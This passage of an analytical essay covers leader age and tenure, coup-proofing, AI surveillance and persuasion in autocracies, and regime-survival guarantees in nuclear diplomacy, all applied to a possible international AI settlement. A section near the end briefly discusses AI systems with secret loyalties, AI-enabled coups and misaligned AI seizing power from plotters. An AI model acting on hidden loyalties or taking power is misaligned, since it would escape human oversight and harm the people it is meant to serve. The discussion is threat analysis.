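But voters may choose older leaders because they expect trouble abroad, so age could be associated with conflict without causing it. To avoid this problem, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) study very close elections between candidates of very different ages in *Leader age and international conflict*. Luck largely decides who wins such an election, so countries that barely elected the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that barely elected the younger one. The countries that elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict.

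The difference was larger in presidential democracies where one party controlled both the presidency and the legislature, and in well-established democracies. This suggests that leaders' age matters most when they are free to make their own decisions. The result also fits research in psychology and criminology showing that aggression declines through adulthood.

For democracies, this is better evidence than the earlier correlation. It does not fully isolate the effect of age, because even when luck determines the winner, the older candidate may have more experience or come from a more cautious party. The study also compares older people with younger ones, so it cannot show that a particular leader becomes more careful with age.

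No similar test exists for autocrats, because they do not face close, fair elections. Bertoli and colleagues mention the Austrian emperor Franz Josef. At 23, he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the advice of the 80-year-old statesman Metternich. That decision contributed to a rivalry in the Balkans that later led him into the First World War. The break with Russia fits the idea that young rulers are rash, but he was 83 when he entered the world war, and one man's life is not much evidence.

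Age can also undo the security that comes with long rule. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2018) links chronic illness to a higher risk that a leader will be deposed, especially in systems with small coalitions. Supporters who stay loyal for future rewards have less reason to do so if the leader may soon die.

In the earlier example, an autocrat with 10 supporters and a selectorate of 20 could keep each supporter loyal for about $18 a year against a challenger offering $100. If supporters think he has a 20% chance of dying each year, and that they would have only a 50% chance of keeping their places under his successor, he must pay each of them about $44. An old or sick autocrat may therefore have a smaller cushion than his years in power suggest, and more to fear from a failure.

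### Leaders in office in December 2026

| Leader | Age | Time in power | Limit on staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 80 | Almost 2 years, after 4 years in 2017–21 | The Constitution bars him from being elected again |
| Xi Jinping, China | 73 | 14 years as head of the Communist Party | None since China abolished the presidential limit in 2018 |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 74 | Almost 27 years, including 4 as prime minister | Can stay until 2036 if he wins again in 2030 |

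The study of close elections suggests that a president of Trump's age will be more cautious than a younger one, but the research on term limits suggests that a president in his final term, like Trump, will be less cautious. Nobody has tested the two effects together. The finding by Conconi and colleagues has little bearing on the United States and China, because it concerns pairs of democracies. The result from Zeigler and colleagues is more relevant, because it concerns which leaders start conflicts. Even so, few elected leaders have governed at 80, so averages based on younger people may not fit Trump.

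Autocrats' estimated odds of starting a dispute peak after 11 years in power. Xi has ruled for 14 years, and the estimates still put his odds at 1.4 times a new leader's. Putin has ruled for 27 years, and his odds would be slightly below a new leader's. But he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when he was 69 and had been in power for 22 years, so neither his age nor his time in power would have helped much in predicting the invasion.

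It is also unclear whether age or tenure explains the curve, because leaders age while in power and Valenzuela Correa and Smith do not include age in their statistical tests. If rulers become more careful with age, that could also explain why autocrats start fewer disputes after year 11. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare rulers who had served equally long but taken power at different ages.

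A leader's age is also only a rough guide to how much time he thinks he has. Xi and Putin, who have talked to each other about people living to 150, may expect to live longer than average life expectancy would suggest.

Younger leaders would not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. According to Binghamton University, foreign rivals test a new leader's willingness to fight, which can escalate crises, although the danger depends on domestic politics and on how the leader took office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite a model by Bradley Smith and William Spaniel in which agreement is easier with an established leader, because the other side has had time to learn what he is like. American negotiators have had 14 years to study Xi. They would know his successor less well, and the successor would not yet know which of his supporters he could trust if an AI settlement proved unpopular.

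## How governments use AI to secure their own rule

Rulers who lose power irregularly usually face exile, prison or death. AI that kept plotters and protesters under control would therefore be valuable to an autocrat even if his country never caught up with the leading AI powers.

### Why coup-proofed armies fight badly

Rulers already have ways to stop soldiers, police and insiders from removing them, which political scientists call coup-proofing. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* lists three: setting up several forces that do the same job, limiting communication between branches, and promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit. Counterbalancing means using other security forces, such as a presidential guard with its own tanks, to keep the army in check.

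Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'État* describes a study by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist them.

Coup-proofing usually weakens the army. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, explains that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular forces and makes it harder for units to work together. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing also damages soldiers' leadership and initiative, and that the more coup-proofed an army is compared with its opponent, the worse it performs.

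According to Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, states that coup-proof their regimes appear substantially less likely to win wars, even after allowing for regime type and material strength. Coup-proofing may not explain all of this difference, since a ruler who fears a coup may already have a discontented army. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) links the practices that weaken armies to regimes that face a serious threat of a coup, and notes that some authoritarian armies fight very well.

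Suppose two countries spend the same amount on a contest, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If coup-proofing wastes 30% of one country's strength, its chance falls from 50% to 41%. Its ruler may accept this if he fears a coup more than defeat. But dividing the army can provoke a coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) describes a significant risk that the military will retaliate, and argues that a dictator's timing is essential.

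### Replacing soldiers and officials with software

AI might give a ruler a force that is both loyal and effective. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that soldiers and police can restrain a government by refusing orders, or by overthrowing it or letting others do so. Automating their work would weaken both restraints. If their owners can control them, AI systems also do not take bribes, build independent power bases or object to orders on grounds of conscience.

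A ruler with a smaller winning coalition could also spend less on loyalty. For example, the leader with a budget of $1,000 and a selectorate of 20 had to pay his 10 supporters a total of $182 a year. If AI replaced five of them, a challenger could offer each of the remaining five $200, so the leader would have to raise their pay to about $26 each, but his total bill would fall to $129. He would save money as long as the AI cost less than $53 a year.

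The people a ruler still needed after adopting AI would be better paid and harder to replace, and would probably include whoever ran the AI. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of people. The report considers AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and cases in which a few people have exclusive access to the most capable models. A ruler could use these methods to escape limits on his power, but his own security chief could use them against him.

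De Bruin's finding suggests another weakness. Counterbalancing works because some soldiers have their own reasons to resist a coup. Software has no career or salary to protect, so a plotter who gained command of every police system and military drone might meet no resistance from them. The ruler could give several agencies separate systems, but this would bring back the poor coordination that weakens divided armies.

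### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that AI helps a government stay in control. Their paper, *AI-tocracy*, studies facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of action between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

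When unrest increased in a prefecture, its police bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, signing about one additional contract for every 27 unrest events. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and signed 1.7 such contracts per quarter, so unrest explains only a small part of what the police bought.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might increase both unrest and AI purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the control of protesters and officials. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 measures including rain, thunder and wind, the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Many of these combinations also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because bad weather can only prevent a protest if people would otherwise have held one. Unrest predicted from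 the weather was also followed by more AI purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the estimate made without weather data.

To find out whether police AI reduced unrest, the researchers tested whether the same kind of weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. They could not simply compare places with more and less AI, because the police bought more where unrest was common. Weather that would bring 10 additional events of unrest to a prefecture with an average amount of police AI would bring seven or eight to one whose total was one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect.

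This second result is less certain than the first. The weather is close to random, but prefectures that had already bought more AI may differ from the rest in other ways. Two of the four main estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level. Still, AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect competent or technologically advanced local government. Censorship could also hide protests in places with more surveillance, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

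The study also supports the idea that governments need fewer people when they use AI. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The government still depended on people to run the system and act on its results, but they needed different skills.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their evidence also predates the widespread use of AI systems that can read messages and hold conversations. Such systems might make surveillance more effective, but they could also help protesters organise, so the figures from 2014–2020 do not apply directly to today's AI.

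### What the firms gained

Autocrats often discourage innovation because successful entrepreneurs cannot trust the government to respect their property or freedom. Beraja and colleagues give the example of Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, whom the authorities detained for months after he angered the Communist Party. But a government that needs AI to stay in power has a reason to protect the people who make it.

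The researchers followed firms that won their first government contract from a public security agency in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Over the next two years, each produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were commercial products, such as a visual recognition system for shops. Police contracts gave firms revenue and access to large amounts of government data, which they could also use for other products.

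Firms that win police contracts may have better political connections or more talented engineers, but before they won the contracts, their output was not growing faster than other firms' output. They also outperformed firms whose first contracts came from other government bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts produced less because others had won them, but could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI.

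*AI-tocracy* calls this "frontier innovation", which a footnote defines as new products in an advanced field, whether or not they moved the frontier. Producing another facial-recognition program does not bring a country much closer to artificial superintelligence. But a profitable AI industry could help a government that later decided to race for superintelligence, because it would already have engineers, data and established firms.

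The contracts also increased exports. Firms that won police contracts after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won other government contracts in the same conditions. This difference is large in relative terms because few firms exported at all. The researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 facial-recognition firms. The database also includes deals with suppliers outside China, such as German security equipment for a bridge in southern China and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police. A ruler whose country has no advanced AI industry can therefore buy surveillance technology from abroad, but then depends on a foreign supplier for updates and repairs.

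### Changing minds instead of watching people

Leaders can also use AI to persuade people, which may be more useful to an elected leader than surveillance. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who needs majority support for a policy and can pay to change public opinion. The leader knows which of two policies he wants now but may want the other later.

Suppose 70% of the public supports the policy a leader wants now, and there is an even chance that he will want the opposite next year. Getting his way is worth 250 to him each year, and moving opinion by a given number of percentage points costs the square of that number. Moving it 20 points, to an even split, would cost 400, which is more than he would gain, so he leaves opinion alone. If AI cuts these costs to a quarter, he will lower support for his own policy to about 63% this year, so that reversing the policy next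 year would cost less. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", because the leader benefits from keeping the public divided almost equally.

A leader who wanted to be free to switch between racing for AI dominance and accepting a settlement would have the same incentive, because he would not want voters to become firmly attached to either policy. A divided public would suit him, but it might make a foreign government doubt that an agreement would last.

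The result changes if two opposing parties take turns in power. Each then has a reason to move opinion far enough from an even split that the other cannot easily move it back, so cheaper persuasion could either increase or reduce division. Kunievsky does not assume that the leader is selfish or unselfish, so a leader might also use persuasion to build support for a policy that serves the public well. The model is not based on data and assumes that persuasion works, so it can explain why a leader might want better persuasive AI but not how much he could achieve with it.

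### Does control at home require a race?

The Chinese evidence suggests that mature technology can give a ruler useful protection. Facial recognition reduced unrest years before today's most capable AI models existed. Prefectural governments bought it to deal with local problems, and the main analysis excludes central government contracts, so the study offers little evidence that national leaders want to dominate other countries.

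A ruler's surveillance systems have to be better than whatever his domestic opponents use, but not necessarily better than a foreign rival's. If dissidents gained access to stronger models, he would need to improve his systems, but he could do that without leading the world in AI. He would have more reason to pursue frontier AI if a foreign government could use superior AI to turn his citizens against him.

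Better protection at home may even make a ruler more willing to settle. The ruler in the earlier example would lose office irregularly. The table shows how his break-even win probability changes if surveillance AI reduces his chance of removal from certainty to one in four. The citizens' break-even probability is 0.73.

| What would put him in danger at home | Without surveillance AI | With surveillance AI |
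|---|---|---|
| Defeat only | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Defeat or settlement | 0.35 | 0.58 |

A ruler who feared that hardliners would overthrow him for signing an agreement becomes less willing to gamble, while one who feared only defeat becomes less cautious, because he is more likely to survive it. In both cases, the ruler's break-even probability moves closer to the citizens'.

The terms of the settlement matter too. If it required the ruler to dismantle his surveillance systems, his removal would be certain, whereas losing the race would leave those systems in place. He would then prefer to race even if he had no chance of winning. He would accept an agreement that limited only the most powerful models much more easily, but it would leave his citizens under surveillance. Negotiators might also find it hard to separate frontier models from surveillance, because the same data centre could train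 a frontier model or analyse video from police cameras, and a secretive ruler might see any inspection of it as a threat.

Concern for security at home could still lead to a race. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups try to compensate by seeking alliances or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An autocrat might seek advanced AI weapons for the same reason, especially if a small group of trusted engineers could operate them. But if AI allowed him to reunite his army without fearing a coup, he would have less weakness to make up for.

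*Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that countries relying on people for defence and economic development will fall behind countries that give more power to AI. A ruler who wanted only peace at home might therefore join an AI race out of fear of rival countries. An elected leader could share that fear, which is a different motive from wanting domestic control.

### How frontier AI could threaten the ruler who owns it

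Facial recognition can be used to identify protesters but not to plan a coup. More capable AI systems might help someone plan one, and the people who built or operated those systems would be best placed to use them. A company with the best model could become too important for the government to punish. A security chief with access to that model could learn which of his colleagues were loyal and might no longer need many of them to take power.

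The AI systems might also become a threat. One commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those of their users, to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. A sitting ruler who replaced most of his soldiers and officials with AI would face a similar problem.

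A leader might also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who rely on AI to advise them on policy, draft their laws and explain existing law. They would still hold office, but AI would in effect make many of their decisions.

These dangers could cancel out a leader's personal gain from winning. Suppose he would gain one unit of utility from victory, which lowers his break-even win probability from 0.73 to 0.50. If victory also brought a one-in-four chance that whoever controlled the winning system would overthrow him, and he would then lose that unit and three more, his break-even probability would return to 0.73. A higher chance of being overthrown would make him more cautious than his citizens.

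However, he might try to reduce the danger without deliberately slowing down. He could put the leading laboratory under a loyal relative, divide its work among competing teams or limit what researchers tell one another. These are the methods rulers use to coup-proof armies, and they would probably make AI research slower and less effective too. They could also make it less safe, since a manager chosen for loyalty may be reluctant to report bad news and divided teams may not learn from one another's accidents.

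## Historical cases of trading restraint in weapons for regime survival

A ruler who expects to lose his office or his life if he settles has a reason to race that money may not remove. Outside powers could promise not to overthrow him if he accepts limits, but such a regime-survival guarantee helps only as far as he believes it. In the example of two countries dividing a 1,000-fold increase in resources, suppose a ruler gains one unit of utility by winning and loses three by settling or by losing the race. Racing is then his better choice if he has any chance of winning. If he fully believed a promise that removed his loss from settling, racing would be his better choice only if his chance of winning exceeded 75%.

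| Ruler's confidence that the promise will hold | Break-even win probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.74 |

With a 60% chance of winning, he settles only if he is a little over 70% sure of the promise.

Governments have mostly made such promises to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) explains why the promises are hard to make believable while also threatening the target. A target gives in only if it believes that doing so will keep it safe, but whatever makes the threat more frightening also makes that harder to believe. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. American national security strategies contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

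### Libya, 2003–2011

Until 1998, the United States wanted to remove Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and Libyan officials saw nothing to gain by giving up their nuclear programme. The United States and Britain then split their demands. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would end only if Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

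Fear of an American attack was not enough to make Gaddafi disarm. He thought one more likely after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he expanded his nuclear programme. Libya paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When secret talks on the weapons began in 2003, Libya asked for a non-aggression pact, but the American and British negotiators said it had to disarm first. Gaddafi suspected an ambush, according to his son Seif.

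In October 2003, American and British agents removed centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They told Gaddafi's intelligence chief privately instead of announcing it, and Seif later said this convinced his father that the two governments wanted a deal and not a pretext for war. President George W. Bush sent a letter, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned Gaddafi. On 19 December, Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts had already inspected its sites. Libya also agreed to admit the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and by September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan had left the country.

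The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and, in 2006, restored full diplomatic relations. It never put a security promise in writing, but Britain did in a joint letter of June 2006, in which Britain and Libya each renounced force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence".

In 2011, Libyans revolted and Gaddafi's forces attacked them. NATO bombed those forces, and rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October. Pauly concludes that Britain and the United States broke their promises. He compared memoirs of the White House meetings and found that the 2003 bargain played almost no part in the decision to intervene. A few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran would conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

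Libya had only nine centrifuges running as a unit in 2002, so Gaddafi gave up only the chance of a future deterrent. A bomb might have deterred NATO from intervening in 2011, but it would not have stopped the revolt.

### North Korea, 1994–2018

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors and formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

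In September 2005, after talks among six countries, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading. North Korea tested its first bomb a year later. It then shut down and partly disabled its Yongbyon reactor complex, but the talks collapsed in a dispute over how to verify the rest of its nuclear program. Another deal in February 2012 fell apart within weeks over a North Korean rocket launch.

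In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the Libyan bargain as a way of disarming a country before attacking it. When President Trump's adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model in 2018, Trump said that Kim Jong Un would stay in power if he made a deal, but suggested that North Korea could share Libya's fate if he did not. This combination of promise and threat clearly illustrates Pauly's dilemma. At their summit in Singapore in June 2018, Trump promised security guarantees and Kim promised complete denuclearisation, but they made no arrangements for inspection. Their next summit failed in 2019, and North Korea kept its weapons.

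These agreements are not a clear test of whether a guarantee works, because neither side fully kept its promises. North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners never finished the reactors they had promised. Still, inspectors and material rewards kept the Yongbyon reactor idle for eight years, longer than any later agreement lasted.

### Ukraine and South Africa

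When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of their launch systems. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and money for dismantling. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996, and Ukraine accepted IAEA inspections as a member of the NPT.

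American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine. If someone broke the promises, the signatories only had to consult one another and, if nuclear weapons were involved, go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

These promises protected the country but not its rulers. Leonid Kravchuk, who negotiated much of the bargain as president, lost an election five months before his successor signed it. In March 2014, after protests drove out President Viktor Yanukovych, Vladimir Putin suggested that if his removal had been a revolution, Ukraine was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing.

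South Africa dismantled six bombs without any foreign promise of protection. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ended the programme. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built the bombs. IAEA inspectors then checked its production records and enriched uranium stock. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa had faded, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers also suspect that he did not want the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election, to inherit nuclear weapons.

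De Klerk's private loss from giving up power depended mainly on his opponents at home. They agreed to share power for a time, protect civil servants' jobs and grant amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes, and he became a deputy president in 1994. Keeping nuclear weapons could have done little to improve those terms, so he lost little by giving them up. A government that expected to lose power might have a similar reason to dismantle AI surveillance before its opponents took over.

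### Iran, 2015–2026

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close IAEA inspection in return for sanctions relief. The agreement included no promise to leave Iran's rulers in power. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses the bargaining with Iran as evidence that assurances can help secure concessions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites.

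The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after nuclear talks in Geneva. NPR's *Iranian supreme leader killed in Israeli airstrike, Trump says* (2026) describes a campaign intended to topple the regime. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening strikes. Trump urged Iranians to "seize control of your destiny", according to AP's *U.S., Israel launch attack on Iran* (2026). He also offered Revolutionary Guards immunity if they laid down their arms and threatened them with "certain death" if they did not, according to ABP Live's *Trump Signals Regime Change* (2026). Such an amnesty makes a ruler less secure because it rewards his guards for deserting him.

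After a ceasefire in April, the two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that contained something close to a survival guarantee. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) quotes a mutual promise not to start any war and not to threaten or use force. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all sanctions. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a draft that waived the sanctions without permanently ending them, so Washington could have restored them.

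Fighting resumed within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships. The 60 days set aside for negotiating a final deal ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that talks were still deadlocked on 1 December and that the United States was blockading Iranian ports. On 4 December, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran had suffered three attacks during negotiations but was still willing to talk. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* lists a guarantee against new attacks among Iran's conditions.

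The nuclear danger may have grown. In Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), officials cite intelligence that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably deep under a mountain. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors during the war, and one European official says it has "every incentive" to pursue a secret programme. In La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026), a spokesman for an Iranian parliamentary committee calls leaving the NPT a serious national demand, though he does not speak for the government.

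### Promises to a state, a ruling group or one person

Khamenei died, but the regime survived, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader. A promise can therefore succeed for a ruling group but fail for its leader.

| Promise made to | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Ukraine's borders, 1994 | A coup, revolt or election can still remove the ruler |
| The ruling group | A promise not to seek a change of political system | Colleagues can still replace the ruler |
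| One person | Trump's offer to Kim, 2018 | Supporters may lose everything, so they may block the deal |

Britain's 2006 letter belongs in the first row. It did not cover an attempt by Libyans themselves to overthrow Gaddafi, which is what happened. A promise to help a ruler against his own people would have covered this, but few democratic governments could keep such a promise while he was shooting protesters, and many of his citizens would be right to object to it.

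### Why the promises are hard to believe

Accepting limits usually weakens a side just when it most needs the other side to keep its word. Suppose a foreign power would gain 10 from overthrowing a ruler, but would lose 15 in the attempt while he has his weapon and 4 once he has given it up. He is safe without a promise until he disarms, after which only the promise protects him. The same problem arises when a payment strengthens a rival enough to make an attack worthwhile. Inspections can add to the danger by revealing targets to the foreign power.

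A promise can also break down after the government that made it changes. The Agreed Framework, the bargain with Libya and the 2015 agreement with Iran all broke down under the American president who succeeded the one who made them. Putin broke the promises to Ukraine that Boris Yeltsin had signed for Russia. If a promise has a 90% chance of surviving each presidential term, it has a 73% chance of surviving three terms and a 66% chance of surviving four. The ruler who needs just over 70% confidence would accept a promise that had to last 12 years but not 16. An old ruler might not need more than 12 years, though his younger colleagues would. A promise can also fail without a change of president, as the 2026 memorandum did in two weeks.

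Other governments may attack too. The negotiators with Libya kept Israel and American hardliners out of their talks until they had a deal. The secrecy helped them reach an agreement, but keeping a deal secret does not bind people who learn of it later.

### Exile and amnesty

Exile instead protects a ruler by letting him leave power safely. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, found that 52 countries had taken in at least one exiled dictator since 1946. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, for example, went to Hawaii, and Uganda's Idi Amin went to Saudi Arabia.

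International prosecution has made exile less attractive to some rulers. In 1998, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet, who had legal protection at home. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) finds that until then, leaders responsible for mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely to go, while other leaders go as often as before. The end of the Cold War also gave the superpowers less reason to shelter old allies, but that should have reduced exile for both groups. Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution probably deters some atrocities and leads guilty rulers to fight on in civil wars.

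Rulers can still find safe exile with the right host. In 2017, the Gambian ruler Yahya Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that is not a member of the International Criminal Court, after the United Nations and two African organisations pledged in writing to respect his security and rights. Krcmaric gave Syria's Bashar al-Assad as an example of a ruler who clung to power because exile had become unsafe. But Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) cites reports that he dines well and plays video games there.

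Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025), in *Life after exile*, find that most exiled leaders eventually return home and resume power. They question studies that count exile as a punishment alongside prison and execution. Goemans counts it in his figure that 80% of leaders who lost power irregularly were punished, but only 40% suffered prison, house arrest or death. If exile did a ruler no harm, the break-even win probability for one who would lose office whether he was defeated or settled would rise from 0.35 to 0.47. But his successors may not want to let him go into exile. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, argue that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left.

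A constitution can protect former dictators at home. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They found that outgoing dictators were less likely to be severely punished if a constitution they had imposed stayed in force, partly because the military and friendly politicians kept some influence. This protection does not depend on foreign elections, but it may leave a new democracy with rules its voters did not choose.

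### What carries over to an AI settlement

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI could still retaliate against an attack and would be less exposed than Gaddafi was. A settlement between great powers may therefore be easier to reach than the nuclear cases suggest. But if advanced AI could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, a leader who fell behind would be exposed as Gaddafi was, and would also have to rely on a rival's promise not to attack.

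Compliance with limits on AI would be harder to prove. Workers could ship Libya's centrifuges abroad, but a laboratory can hide a copy of a model. Inspectors might count chips in large data centres, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that better data and algorithms would still improve models under a limit on the computing power used for training. A ruler who had complied might be unable to prove it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that nobody could find afterwards.

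American officials have sometimes promised not to seek to change China's political system. Secretary of State Antony Blinken did so in a speech in May 2022, and according to the Chinese account of a meeting in Bali that November, President Biden told Xi Jinping the same. Less than two years before Blinken's speech, his predecessor, Mike Pompeo, had called on free nations to induce China to change. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the Trump administration said it did not want to impose democratic change on other countries. Less than three months later, Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government. China's nuclear weapons make an attack like the one on Iran unlikely, but Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that a promise about sanctions, propaganda or support for dissidents would outlast the president who made it.

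Several recent proposals would reward countries for restraint in other ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war over an American lead. The United States then lets China verify that American development has slowed, and might also share its previous generation of models or some of its economic gains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would pool resources so that countries can benefit from AI without funding their own programmes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing technology could attract states behind the frontier to an agreement. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a joint American and Chinese AI project "neither feasible nor desirable" and favours one limited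 to the United States and its allies.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) deals more directly with broken promises. It describes using devices built into AI hardware to enforce limits on capability, and considers giving states a veto over one another's development. A country could also share a model in a form that the recipient could run privately and the provider could never take back, whereas Iran's sanctions relief could be withdrawn. But the recipient could then break the agreement and keep the model.

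Finke assumes, less hopefully, that no such hardware exists and that great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. He would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. If the other side changed its mind, a ruler would then have some time to prepare, which neither Gaddafi nor Khamenei had.

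These proposals benefit countries, but a ruler may fear his own colleagues more than foreign powers. Suppose settling would give him a 30% chance of removal by foreign powers and a separate 30% chance of removal by hardliners at home, with the same three-unit loss in each case. His break-even win probability would be 0.45. A completely believable foreign promise not to remove him would raise it only to 0.60, well below the citizens' 0.73.

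Making concessions can be politically dangerous for Iranian leaders at home. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, was hurt politically by his link to an interim agreement, according to Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," Eyre told Reuters. European officials think a deal is likely only if both sides make their concessions to third parties, chiefly the Gulf states, so that Iran's leaders can say they met their neighbours' demands rather than America's.

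## China and Russia: personal power and what their leaders say and do about AI

Iran's leaders fear colleagues who might call them soft. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have spent years removing people who could threaten them in that way, though neither can be sure he has removed them all.

Political scientists measure this kind of power with indexes of personalism. For *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz scored each dictatorship from 0 to 1 for each year, using eight questions such as whether the ruler personally decides who gets high office and whether he purges officers without trial. In a related classification, they class China as a party regime and Russia since 1993 as a personalist one. Their data end in 2010, two years before Xi became head of the Communist Party, so they don't measure how far he has changed China's regime.

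The table applies three questions of this kind to both men. It is a rough judgement and not a score.

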